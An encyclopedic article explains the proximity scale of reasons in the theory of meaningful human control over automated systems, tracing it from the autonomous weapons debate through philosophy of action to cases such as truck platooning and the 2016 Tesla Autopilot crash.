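# The Proximity Scale of Reasons in Meaningful Human Control

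## Meaningful human control and the question of whose reasons count

The proximity scale of reasons is a model from the ethics of technology. It orders the human reasons that an automated system might respond to by how closely they influence the system's behaviour, from a driver's intention to brake now to traffic laws and a society's values. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) proposed it in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, with automated cars in mind, to fix a weakness in a theory of "meaningful human control". Meaningful human control is the kind of human control over an automated system that keeps people morally responsible for what it does, even when nobody is operating it. The theory grew out of a debate about weapons, and some of its features are hard to understand without that history.

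### Origin in the debate on autonomous weapons

In March 2013 a British defence minister assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But according to a doctrine note that the Ministry of Defence had issued in 2011, an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire on the evidence of its own sensors, with no human authorising the shot, so long as its controlling system properly assessed what the laws of war require. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, pointed out the mismatch.

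Article 36 objected that requiring only "human control" excludes almost nothing, because a person sets the mission's parameters however autonomous the weapon is. It therefore called for meaningful human control over individual attacks and listed minimum requirements. The people planning an attack need adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects there, and why a particular object has been suggested as a target. A human operator has to start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

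UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people were already repeating "meaningful human control" without the words "over individual attacks", which left open whether they meant control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. Diplomats still have not agreed on the wording. The working draft of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) accepts either term if the text describes the control properly. Around 100 countries want binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by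 2028*, reported that the November 2026 talks in Geneva ended with a pledge to develop rules within two years, without settling whether they will be binding.

### Responsibility gaps

Much of the unease about autonomous weapons concerns blame. If a machine selects a target by itself and kills civilians, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer may each have a good excuse. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The discussion goes back to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that people can fairly be blamed only for what they could to some degree predict and control, and that machine learning makes both harder.

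Definitions of a responsibility gap vary in strictness. For Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, a gap is a situation in which no moral agent is responsible, and meaningful human control is the right kind of control to avoid one. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, also count situations in which responsibility is merely difficult to attribute. A thorough accident inquiry might close some gaps of this second kind by finding who was responsible, but it could not close a gap in Veluwenkamp's sense, because no one would be responsible.

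Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had earlier distinguished four responsibility gaps, each corresponding to a different sense of responsibility. A culpability gap exists when nobody is blameworthy for the harm. A moral accountability gap exists when the people who are part of a system cannot understand its behaviour or explain it to others, and a public accountability gap exists when officials cannot do so before the forum to which they answer. An active responsibility gap exists before anything has gone wrong, when people cannot meet their obligations concerning the technology, such as keeping it from causing harm. More explainable software might narrow the accountability gaps without narrowing the culpability gap, which is why Santoni de Sio and colleagues favour a remedy that covers all four.

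Cars raise the same difficulty. In 2018 an automated car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, lists the candidates for responsibility: the car's designers, the software engineers, the test driver on board, the legislators who allowed such cars on public roads, Uber, or all of them together. Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist, or that AI has created any new ones. The theory of meaningful human control does not depend on settling that dispute, since someone who thinks there is always a responsible person may still want cars to be designed so that it is clear who that person is and that person is able to act.

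### Tracking and tracing

By the late 2010s the principle had wide support but no agreed content. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, complained that neither policy-makers nor engineers knew what rules or design guidelines should follow from it. They looked for an answer in the philosophy of free will, where "control" already had a developed meaning. Philosophers there ask how people can be responsible for their actions if those actions have causes like any other event. Compatibilists reply that people can be responsible even so, provided they had the right kind of control.

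John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave an influential version of this reply in 1998, which they called "guidance control". They set two conditions on the mental mechanism that leads to an action. First, it must be moderately responsive to reasons, which means that across a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it can register a strong reason to act differently and change the action. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help, accept that she ought to go out, and stay indoors. Her mechanism registers the reason but does not react to it, so she has an excuse. Second, the mechanism must be the agent's own. The agent must believe, on good evidence, that her choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for it. People who settle an important matter by tossing a coin own the result because they chose to rely on the coin, but a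 victim of brainwashing does not own what follows, even if he now reasons fluently.

Unlike Fischer and Ravizza, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the mechanism through which people act. A commander who sends out a drone acts partly through the drone, much as she acts partly through her own nervous system, so the two conditions can apply to the drone as well. In their account, responsiveness to reasons becomes tracking, and ownership becomes tracing.

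Tracking is the condition that a system's behaviour varies with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The 2018 formulation requires the system to be "responsive to the *human* moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and hardware separate the people from the effects. The term comes from Robert Nozick's analysis of knowledge, on which a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false, and would have believed it had it been true. Roughly, a car that meets the tracking condition would stop at a crossing if the relevant people had sufficient reason for it to stop, and would drive on if they had none. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury column moves with the temperature of a room but stays put when only the humidity changes.

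Tracking therefore concerns what a system would do in other circumstances, and a good record is weak evidence for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies, which did well on new photographs only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background and the husky pictures did not. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The 2018 account requires an automated system to follow both the facts and the reasons people have in light of them. The classifier fails on the facts, but a system can also get the facts right and fail to adjust to the reasons.

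A system can meet the tracking condition and still do great harm. Suppose a commander uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that tracking is satisfied because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though they are bad, and that the commander is plainly culpable. They regard meaningful human control as necessary for a good system but not sufficient. This verdict is slightly at odds with a definition in terms of moral reasons, and critics have since asked whether tracking concerns the reasons that move people to act or those that actually count in favour of acting.

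Tracing is the condition that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and their own responsibility for it. The model is a drunk driver, who may be unable to control anything when he crashes but whose responsibility traces back to his earlier choice to drink, knowing that he would drive. With automated systems, responsibility may trace back to a different person, such as a designer or an inspector, but that person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. Neither group meets the tracing condition, so there is a responsibility gap even though nobody intended any misuse.

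Neither condition requires a person to operate the machine directly. Article 36 had demanded that an operator start each attack, and several scholars likewise insist on a human decision close in time to it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue instead that a person can control an outcome from a distance, without being its proximate cause, if the technology and institutions in between are good enough. They doubted that the weapons and military training of their day met that standard. Still, the theory is attractive for self-driving cars because it allows for control from a distance.

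### Automated cars and the system around them

Engineers grade such cars from level 0 to level 5 on a scale published by the standards body SAE International. At level 0 the driver does all the driving, and the car provides at most warnings or momentary help. A level 1 car can steer or regulate its speed, and a level 2 car can do both together, but the driver has to supervise constantly and still counts as driving. From level 3 upwards the person in the seat is not driving while the automation is on, though a level 3 car may prompt that person to take over. A level 4 car can drive without human help under set conditions, for instance on certain roads, and a level 5 car can do so anywhere. The SAE levels grade the automation and are unrelated to the levels of the proximity scale, which are classes of reasons.

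Mecacci and Santoni de Sio concentrate on dual-mode vehicles, cars that a person can drive manually or put into an automated mode. Their main example is Tesla's Autopilot. In 2016 a Tesla Model S in Autopilot mode, a level 2 system, failed to detect a lorry crossing the road and drove into it, killing the Tesla's driver. The company argued in its defence that he had not been monitoring the car despite repeated warnings. This defence looks weaker under the tracing condition, because the driver carried the responsibility while the manufacturer knew what the system could not do. The driver had perhaps not been properly trained, and the product's name suggested more than the car could deliver. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio see this separation of knowledge from responsibility as a general hazard of dual-mode vehicles.

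In this theory, the "system" that should be under meaningful human control is a sociotechnical system rather than the car alone: devices together with the people, organisations, rules and infrastructure around them. There are arguments for defining it this broadly, although doing so can look like a convenient way of making the theory cover everything. Many of the reasons that ought to shape a car's behaviour come from outside the car. A traffic light reflects the intentions of the road authority that installed it, and a speed limit those of a legislature, so a car that responds to them is responding indirectly to human reasons. Changing the car's surroundings can also be an alternative to changing the car. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a vehicle that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists. One remedy is better software. Another is a separate lane, which keeps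 the car away from them and may keep it under meaningful human control with its software unchanged. Drivers are also part of the system, so their training and licensing are part of its design.

A car could therefore need less human driving and yet be under more human control, as long as the whole arrangement responds to designers, policy-makers and the public as well as to the person on board. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio concede that this notion of control is more demanding than the one engineers usually use. It also allows a company or a state, as well as a driver, to count as a controller.

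### Which reasons, and whose

Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that they do not specify whose reasons a system should track. Their only explicit restriction is that the reasons be human. A car might satisfy the condition by following its operator, or by ignoring the operator in some situations and following a legislator or a programmer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that an automated car should obey all the traffic rules and respect some of the unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not one driver's idiosyncratic reading of those conventions. These requirements are sensible, but they do not follow from the definition of tracking.

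Kozlovski describes a passenger who wants to get home in time for a football match, but also wants to arrive safely and avoid sharp turns at speed. He does not mind going slightly over the limit or ignoring a stop sign that other drivers often overlook, but traffic law forbids both. Some of the passenger's reasons conflict with each other, and others conflict with the public's. A car that tracked all of these reasons equally could not choose a speed. Seven years after the tracking condition was published, Kozlovski still considers it a primary challenge to decide whose and which reasons to track, and what to do when they conflict. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues approached the question from an engineering perspective, asking how to define the relevant human in a given circumstance.

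Some of the openness is deliberate. Which reasons are relevant depends on the setting. A care robot, for example, should presumably react more readily to a user's distress than a robot in a shop. Santoni de Sio and colleagues add that it is mostly for society to decide which agents and reasons count, and that nobody should standardise the choice once and for all. Two people can therefore accept the tracking condition and agree on every fact about a car's behaviour, yet disagree about whether the car meets the condition because they differ over which norms the car should follow.

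An engineer, however, has to build something in the meantime. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio worry that if she has only a vaguely specified space of "relevance" to guide her, her choices will be arbitrary and therefore morally problematic. They think she lacks a way to identify and sort the reasons in play, and a framework that represents how those reasons relate to one another and to the system's behaviour. They do not claim that a theory could make the normative decisions for her. For example, a driver's wish to turn left, her plan to get home and the law on right of way may all bear on the same movement of the car, but the 2018 definition of tracking does not specify how the three are related.

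## The theories of driving and of action behind the scale

Traffic psychologists and philosophers of action had each developed ways to relate a small movement, such as a turn of the steering wheel, to the larger purposes behind it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio drew on both fields to build the proximity scale. These theories mostly explain how a person's purposes relate to their own conduct, and some suit the scale better than others.

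### Michon's three levels of driving

In 1985 the Dutch psychologist John Michon divided the task of driving into three levels. Strategic tasks concern the whole trip, tactical tasks the manoeuvres along the way, and operational tasks the handling of the car. Higher levels coordinate and constrain lower ones. For example, a driver who has chosen the motorway will have to merge into traffic, and once she has picked a gap, she has to steer and accelerate to reach it. The division was probably already in use, since *Theme I* (Moraal, 1985), a conference paper from that September, presented it as a general way of classifying driver behaviour.

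Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala (2025), in *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*, use the levels to list what a realistic computer model of a driver would have to reproduce. The strategic level includes the route, the choice whether to use driver assistance, and the priorities of the trip, such as punctuality or fuel economy. Overtaking and judging whether a gap in crossing traffic is wide enough are tactical, while keeping the car in its lane and working the pedals are operational. *Learning Personalized Discretionary Lane-Change Initiation for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2020) gives the levels different timescales: minutes or hours for strategic decisions, seconds for tactical ones and hundreds of milliseconds for operational ones.

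Software for automated cars has a structure similar to Michon's model. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (2020) describes a route planner that passes a plan to a behaviour planner. The behaviour planner chooses manoeuvres, and a trajectory planner turns them into a path the car can follow. This similarity makes Michon's model convenient for engineers, but it also means the model fits a machine as easily as a human driver.

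Mecacci and Santoni de Sio admit that it is unclear how Michon's levels bear on control in general, but they still derive a notion of control from the levels. On their paraphrase, a vehicle is under an agent's control to the extent that it responds to the agent's plans, manoeuvres or operations, and the agent loses control only when the vehicle responds to none of these. They find this too undemanding because someone who has merely entered a destination would count as in control, even if she did not understand how the car turned that destination into movements and could not correct it. This division of labour is common in automated driving. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) describes the user determining the strategic tasks while the automation handles the tactical and operational ones. The definition also lets software count as the controlling agent, although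 nobody can hold software responsible for a crash.

The criticism applies more to the paraphrase than to Michon's work. In *Generic Intelligent Driver Support*, Michon and Kuiken (1992) describe an electronic "co-driver" that would help at each level, with a navigation system for planning, a collision avoidance system for manoeuvring, and aids for speed and heading. The co-driver would warn and advise but generally not take over, so Michon and Kuiken had little need to ask how much responsiveness counts as control.

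Mecacci and Santoni de Sio keep the layers of Michon's model, with strategic tasks corresponding to distal reasons on their scale and operational tasks to proximal ones. But Michon's model includes only the driver's reasons. In it, a speed limit is just a condition the driver adapts to, whereas the scale is supposed to include the legislature's reason for setting the limit.

### Anscombe's series of answers

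Philosophy of action offered a more general vocabulary. Anscombe (1957) began *Intention* with three uses of the word "intention". A person may open a door intentionally, enter a flat with the intention of stealing, or intend to go to the cinema tonight without having done anything about it yet. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who supply these examples, interpret the three uses as different distances from action, since an intention can coincide with an action, accompany it or come before it. Anscombe was more interested in how the uses are connected. Speaks (2004) explains in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* that she thought it implausible that "intention" simply has several senses, as "bank" does.

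She approached the connection through the question "Why?". On her account, an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask the agent why she is doing it, meaning for what reason, not on what evidence or from what mere cause. The question does not apply if the agent was unaware of doing it. A man may know that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's plank, so the same action can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another.

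Anscombe's main example is a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. Somebody has contaminated the source with a slow poison and has told him so. The leaders of a murderous state live in the house with their families, and the poisoner hopes that better men will take power once they are dead. The man moves his arm up and down to pump, pumps to replenish the water supply, and replenishes it to poison the inhabitants. Anscombe treats these as descriptions of one action, ordered so that each later description gives an intention behind the earlier ones.

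Other descriptions of what he is doing are true but do not belong in the series. His muscles are contracting, the pump is clicking out a rhythm, and his arm is casting a shadow that looks like a face. In an imagined dialogue in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, he is asked about the muscles and the rhythm, and replies that he had not realised he was doing those things.

The questions can also lead beyond the present action, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The man may say that he is poisoning the household to bring good men into power, which is a result he hopes for, not another description of what he is doing at the pump. For Anscombe, there is no further "What for?" to ask once he has said what is desirable about what he wants. She rejected the old argument that everything a person does must aim at a single final end.

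An observer cannot work out the series from the movements alone. Anscombe varies the case so that the man knows about the poison but says he did not care about it and was only doing his job. His arm moves and the inhabitants die as before, but if he is telling the truth, he does not intend to poison them. For the scale, this means that two people could want the same behaviour from a car for different series of reasons.

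Anscombe insisted that she was describing an order, not a psychological process, so the man need not have rehearsed the steps in his head. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio follow her in holding that intentions matter mainly because they make sense of behaviour. Yet they define the scale by how closely reasons influence a system's behaviour, which sounds causal, and an engineer could hardly build a car to respond to reasons that had no effect on it. Speaks reduces this tension by arguing that Anscombe did not deny that reasons can be causes, only that they must all be "mental causes", meaning things like a sudden image or a knock at the door that prompt someone to act. Reasons can therefore have an order of explanation and also causal influence, though a reason that comes late in the explanation is not necessarily remote in the chain of causes.

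Speaks thinks that Anscombe's definition of intentional action fails, partly because people who deceive themselves can act intentionally without knowing why. Even if that objection is correct, the scale can still hold, because it uses her ordering but does not depend on her definition.

### Plans, and near and distant intentions

Michael Bratman, writing in the 1980s, started with intentions for the future, which Anscombe had largely set aside until she had dealt with intentional action. He argued that such intentions are typically parts of larger plans, which help people coordinate their activities over time and with other people. Suppose a driver decides on Monday to collect her sister from the station at six on Friday. The decision settles the matter, so she does not weigh it again every morning. It leads her to work out when to leave and which road to take, and it rules out a meeting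 across town at half past five. A wish would not guide her planning in this way. She could rationally wish to do both even if she knew they were incompatible, but she could not rationally intend to do both.

Plans of this kind are usually incomplete. The driver decides on lane changes only once she is on the road, though her plan already limits which ones make sense. Michon similarly describes higher tasks as constraining lower ones, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio map his strategic tasks onto Bratman's plans. They treat Michon's three classes of task and the simpler division into near and distant intentions as two ways of dividing a continuous range.

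The terms for that simpler division, "proximal" and "distal", are Alfred Mele's, although Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sometimes attribute them to Bratman. Mele used them in 1992 to distinguish intentions by time, regardless of how much they cover. A proximal intention is for the present moment, and a distal intention is for the nonimmediate future. An intention to brake at a junction ten minutes away is therefore distal, though braking is an operational task in Michon's sense, and an intention to set off for home now is proximal, though it concerns the whole trip. The scale combines time with generality, which usually but not always go together. Élisabeth Pacherie's later classification of intentions separates the two more carefully.

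### Norms as reasons

Laws, unlike a person's own plans, apply to people who had no part in making them. To include laws in the scale, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio draw on Joseph Raz, who argued in 1975 that norms are reasons for action. They take from him the idea that norms coordinate and structure a person's nearer intentions much as plans do.

Raz's account was more specific. He distinguished ordinary reasons for or against an action from exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. One of his examples is a soldier whose commander orders him to take a tradesman's van. The soldier may accept that there are good reasons against taking it and still think that, given the order, he should not act on them. The order need not outweigh those reasons, because it excludes them from his decision. In Raz's view, a mandatory norm is both a reason to do what it requires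 and a reason to disregard some, but not necessarily all, of the reasons against doing so. For example, a red light may exclude being late as a reason to drive on without excluding an ambulance's need to get past.

Raz similarly held that someone who has made a decision has a reason to stop weighing the options. This supports the comparison with plans, which on Bratman's account also resist reconsideration. But Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not use the notion of exclusion. They describe laws more loosely as constraining and coordinating individual plans and intentions.

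It is doubtful whether norms belong in the same series as Anscombe's means and ends. If someone asks a driver why she slowed down in a village, "the limit is 30" is a good answer. Anscombe allowed that people can answer "Why?" without naming an aim, for instance by saying that they acted out of friendship or in revenge for a brother's death. She also discusses "because he told me to" as a case in which reasons and causes are hard to tell apart.

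However, such answers do not extend the series at the pump. Anscombe holds that a person does one thing in order that another should happen only if she treats "but if you do that, the other won't happen" as incompatible with her having that intention. The man could not claim to be pumping in order to poison the household if he accepted that his pumping would poison nobody. The driver makes no comparable claim in her answer, because she does not bring about the speed limit by slowing down.

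If a driver cares about obeying the law, she may slow down in order to obey it, and "obeying the law" is then a wider description of what she is doing. But the speed limit also applies to a driver who has never noticed it, and none of his answers about why he is driving as he is would lead to it. It governs his speed whether he is driving home or to a bar, and it does not explain why he is making the trip. Exclusionary reasons fit the series even less well, since they concern which of his other reasons he may act on and do not give him a further aim.

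Norms and plans both restrict what a person may go on to do. This kind of constraint is closer to Michon's and Bratman's accounts than to Anscombe's series. A scale based on constraint can include laws as well as intentions, but its users cannot assume that each nearer reason is a means to the more distant ones.

### The accordion effect

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the phrase "accordion effect" for the fact that an action can have several valid explanations, some broader than others. They credit the phrase to Donald Davidson and cite his essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". But the phrase is Joel Feinberg's, from 1965, and Davidson adopted it, crediting him, in a different essay, "Agency", in 1971. The essay they cite does contain a related example, in which a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action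 under four descriptions.

Feinberg and Davidson observed that a description of an action can stretch like an accordion to include the action's effects, or shrink to leave them out. If Peter opens a door and the noise startles Paul, we can say that Peter startled Paul, even if he did not intend to, just as the man at the switch did not intend to alert anyone.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the phrase "accordion effect" to reasons instead. When a car steers right, the explanation may be that the driver intends to leave the motorway, that she intends to go home, or that she wants an early night to do well at work the next day. This is Anscombe's series applied to a car, and it excludes unintended consequences. The difference matters for responsibility because the accordion effect in its original sense lets us say that a driver injured a cyclist, but does not show that any reason of hers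 was a reason for the car to do so.

### From a person's action to a machine's behaviour

Philosophers of action used these concepts to explain what people do. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use them to relate human reasons to the behaviour of a system that includes machines, and not all of the concepts apply there unchanged.

Speaks contrasts asking why a man left his wife with asking why a leaf fell from a tree. The leaf had no reasons, so in its case we can only be asking for a cause. "Why did the car brake?" is like the question about the leaf unless we put it to a person, and several people may have answers. The passenger wanted to arrive safely, an engineer wanted the car to keep its distance, and a legislature wanted fewer deaths on the road. Anscombe has no rule for combining such answers because she questions only the man at the pump. The poisoner also has a plan, but it enters the man's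 series only if the man adopts it. A man who is just doing his job is closer to a machine, since his pumping serves a plan he doesn't share.

Anscombe also held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it. A passenger, however, has to look out of the window to know what her car is doing. The nearest case in *Intention* is a man who directs a project without seeing it, and Anscombe asked how he can know what is done if nobody carries out his orders. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's comparison of the machine with a person's own nervous system only partly resolves this difficulty. A person's nervous system usually does what she intends, but engineers have to design and test a car to establish that it responds to her reasons.

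Bratman's demand for consistency weakens when the reasons belong to different people. A driver who intends two incompatible things is irrational, and so has reason to give one up. If a driver intends to hurry and a city council intends to slow the traffic, neither is irrational, and the theory of planning does not determine which should give way. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio set aside the large literature on shared intentions for lack of space. Rationality itself presses a person to fit her near intentions to her own distant plans, but the pressure to fit them to a council's plans has to come from somewhere else, such as the council's legal authority or an engineer who programs the car to keep to the limit.

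## The scale as its authors set it out

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio nevertheless place the driver's reasons and the council's on one scale. They want engineers and policy-makers to use it to identify who is, or could be, in control of a car, but they leave open which reasons the car should follow.

### From the intention to steer to the values of a society

The most proximal reasons are intentions to steer left or right, brake or accelerate. They explain a car's movements in fine detail and usually cannot be broken down into simpler reasons. Their bearer (the person or body that has the reason) is typically the driver or another user of the car.

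Plans are further from the behaviour. A plan to drive to a bar rather than to work explains why a car takes one route and not another, but not why it brakes at a particular moment. The driver carries out a plan through smaller steps. To get home she takes a certain road, and to take that road she brakes, steers right at the crossroads and accelerates again. Plans typically belong to the driver or passenger too, although an organisation such as a company can have them.

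Norms and values sit further along the scale than individual plans. A government expresses its reasons through laws and regulations. Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, also place the softer moral values and norms from which regulations normally stem at this end of the scale. The agents in their account range from the driver at one extreme to society at the other. They point out that legal systems and societies may differ in how much freedom they would give a driver rushing to an emergency room compared with one rushing to work. A car that tracked such values would therefore behave differently in different countries, even if its passengers had the same plans.

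In this model, more complex reasons explain and affect behaviour only through more proximal ones. A speed limit slows a car only because someone acts on it, such as a driver who eases off the accelerator or an engineer who programs the car to keep to the limit.

### Where designers belong

The published diagrams of the scale differ in how they divide it and whom they include. In the caption to their 2019 diagram, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish proximal intentions, distal intentions (which they equate with plans), and a more remote group of values and norms. They add that different agents typically endorse different kinds of reason. In the text, they describe these agents in order, from drivers and final users to the government. Elsewhere in the paper they name designers among the people who may control a car, but they do not place them between the user and the state.

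In *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (2024), Calvert, Johnsen and George filled this gap by adapting a version of the diagram that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had published in 2021. They added designers and policy-makers "to clearly identify their place in the system". Their version in *Automated Vehicles*, a white paper for manufacturers, road authorities and regulators, has one row for reasons and another for the people who exercise control. The reasons are values and norms at the distal end, then plans, then intentions. The people are society, designers and policy-makers, law enforcement, and drivers and passengers. The earlier diagram presumably had the other three groups, since Calvert and colleagues report adding only designers and policy-makers.

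Mecacci and Santoni de Sio redrew the scale for automated mobility in a later paper with the traffic engineer Simeon Calvert, *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023). They caution in the caption that the reasons and agents shown are mainly examples, and say in the text that an engineer who developed a piece of software, or a policy-maker who regulated its use, may count as a controller of the car. They also rank the agents at a zebra crossing in a separate pyramid, where designers do have a level of their own. Pedestrians and other vulnerable road users are at level 1, drivers at level 2, the manufacturer's designers at level 3 and the local road authority at level 4. This ranking is not based on proximity alone, because Mecacci and colleagues consider pedestrians and drivers about equally proximal and separate them only to promote the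 pedestrians' interests.

The original scale has no fixed place for designers, although the reasons of legislators and the public often affect a car's behaviour through designers' work. It is not obvious where designers belong, because their reasons can be remote in time yet concern details of the car's handling. For example, an engineer may decide how hard a car should brake years before anyone rides in it.

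The agents matched with each kind of reason are only its typical bearers. A driver's ambition to do well in her career is a very distal reason for her car to turn, while a police officer who orders her to pull over has a proximal one, even though he acts for the state. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rank reasons, so an agent's position on the scale depends on which of her reasons is at issue.

### A continuous order

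Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe the scale as a continuous space in which only the relative position of reasons matters. We can say that the plan to go home is more distal than the intention to leave the motorway, but not that it is twice as distal. Mecacci and colleagues later call proximity a "unit of measurement", which suggests something more exact, but they too use it to compare reasons without assigning them numbers.

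An example with a vehicle on Mars illustrates why absolute distance on the scale is unimportant. Suppose someone on Earth intends to steer the vehicle away from a crater, and it responds perfectly, but about 14 minutes later because Mars is so far away. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that this delay does not change the order of the reasons. The operator's intention to avoid the crater is still closer to the vehicle's movement than, say, her plan to reach a particular hill. This is their reply to the possible objection that her intention comes too early to be proximal, since a driver's intention to steer normally coincides with the turn or comes just before it.

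Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that the scale does not need the classes, but that they make it easier to see how the scale corresponds to the theories of driving and action that inspired it, and help to connect kinds of reason with kinds of agent. Users of the scale may draw more or fewer distinctions to suit their needs. For example, *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* treats values, norms, plans and intentions as four classes. It gives the plan to rescue all the victims of a fire as an example of a distal reason, and the intention to reallocate decision-making between people and robots as an example of a proximal one.

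This flexibility lets people from different fields use the scale without first agreeing on a list of levels. But whether a car "responds to plans but not to norms" then depends partly on where someone draws the line between plans and norms. People can still compare two particular reasons without drawing that line, provided they agree on which is more distal.

### Several reasons for one turn

In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's example of the car that steers right, there are four good and relevant reasons for the turn: the driver's intention to leave the motorway, her plan to go home, her wish for an early night and her ambition to do well at work.

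These reasons all explain the same turn, but in other circumstances they could call for different actions. If the slip road were closed, the driver would no longer intend to leave the motorway there, but she would still plan to go home, and a car that tracked this plan would look for the next exit. If her own street were flooded, she might give up going home and look for a hotel, because she still wants an early night. A car that follows only her steering movements does not distinguish between these reasons. It doesn't need to while she is driving, because she notices the closed road and forms a new intention herself. Once she hands over the driving, it matters which of her reasons the car can respond to.

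A person may also have a distal reason without any proximal one. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this is the usual situation. A driver who just wants to go home has probably not settled on a particular route or average speed, let alone decided how to accelerate out of each bend. Public transport is a clearer example. A bus or train passenger plans to reach a certain place at a certain time but leaves the rest to others, and could not choose the route or speed even if she wanted to.

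This example matters for automated cars because it shows that people already carry out their plans without controlling the movements involved. The parallel is imperfect because a train with a driver has someone who intends to brake at the next signal, while in a fully automated car there may be nobody who intends to brake at that moment. If distal reasons work only through proximal ones, it is not clear whose proximal reason the passenger's plan works through in such a car. Mecacci and colleagues partly answer this by saying that influence on the scale depends on how directly a reason explains the behaviour as well as on causation. A passenger's plan to get home can explain why a car brakes for a junction even if nobody has thought about the junction.

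### The truck platoon

Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues had already used the distinction between proximal and distal reasons in *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (2018), crediting it to a manuscript on tracking reasons that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio were still preparing. In a truck platoon, lorries drive close together in a line, with the leader setting the route and automation making the others follow. Calvert and colleagues assume a gap of 0.3 seconds, which is too short for a following driver to react to an emergency. The lorry in front also blocks most of his view.

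In their fictional case, John leads a platoon delivering cargo from Eindhoven to the port of Rotterdam. He dislikes the signposted exit and plans to take the next one, but tells nobody. A few of the drivers behind him notice, grab the wheel and leave at the correct exit. The others follow him and end up manoeuvring through a provincial town. Mr Bos, the head of the company, dismisses the drivers who arrived late, because any of them could have turned the wheel.

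Calvert and colleagues think Mr Bos relies on too simple a notion of control. They sort the drivers' reasons into two classes. Proximal reasons are intentions that coincide closely with an action, such as the intention to steer, accelerate or brake. Distal reasons are plans that people form some time before the action, such as skipping an exit, taking a certain road or travelling home safely. The platoon responded to John's intention to drive on and to his plan to avoid the exit. Each following lorry would have responded at once if its driver had steered, but it did not respond to his plan to reach Rotterdam on time.

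They conclude that the late drivers may not be fully responsible for where their lorries went. They also deny that the drivers who took the correct exit were in meaningful control. These drivers were lucky to notice in time, because otherwise their lorries would have carried them past the exit against their plans. This verdict fits the idea that tracking concerns what a system would do in other circumstances, though it may seem harsh on people who did what they meant to do.

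The 2018 classification covers only drivers' intentions and plans. It has no level for norms or values, and it does not list Mr Bos's own interest in a prompt delivery as a separate reason. It classifies skipping an exit as a distal reason, whereas Calvert and Mecacci later call a driver's wish to take an off-ramp a "tactical" reason, using Michon's middle category. The two classifications are compatible, since both place choosing an exit between turning the wheel and reaching the destination.

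### The fatal Tesla crash of 2016

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had discussed the 2016 crash in terms of tracing, asking whether the driver understood the car and his own role. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the tracking condition to the same crash, although they are more interested in dual-mode vehicles in general than in who was to blame.

They begin with the driver's proximal reasons, to which the car responds well. When a competent driver steers right, the car goes right, and when she brakes, it slows down. It enters automated mode when she selects it and returns control when she touches the wheel or the pedals. If the driver in 2016 had braked in time, the car would have stopped before it reached the lorry. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that the car was under human control in this limited sense, but they say this assessment would be sufficient only for an old-fashioned car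 without automation.

The driver also had more distal reasons. He evidently intended to give up operating the car, since he had not touched the controls for a long time, but he also intended to reach his destination safely, without hitting another vehicle. Here these two reasons conflicted. In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's view, the conflict was relatively simple, but Tesla had not designed the car to detect it.

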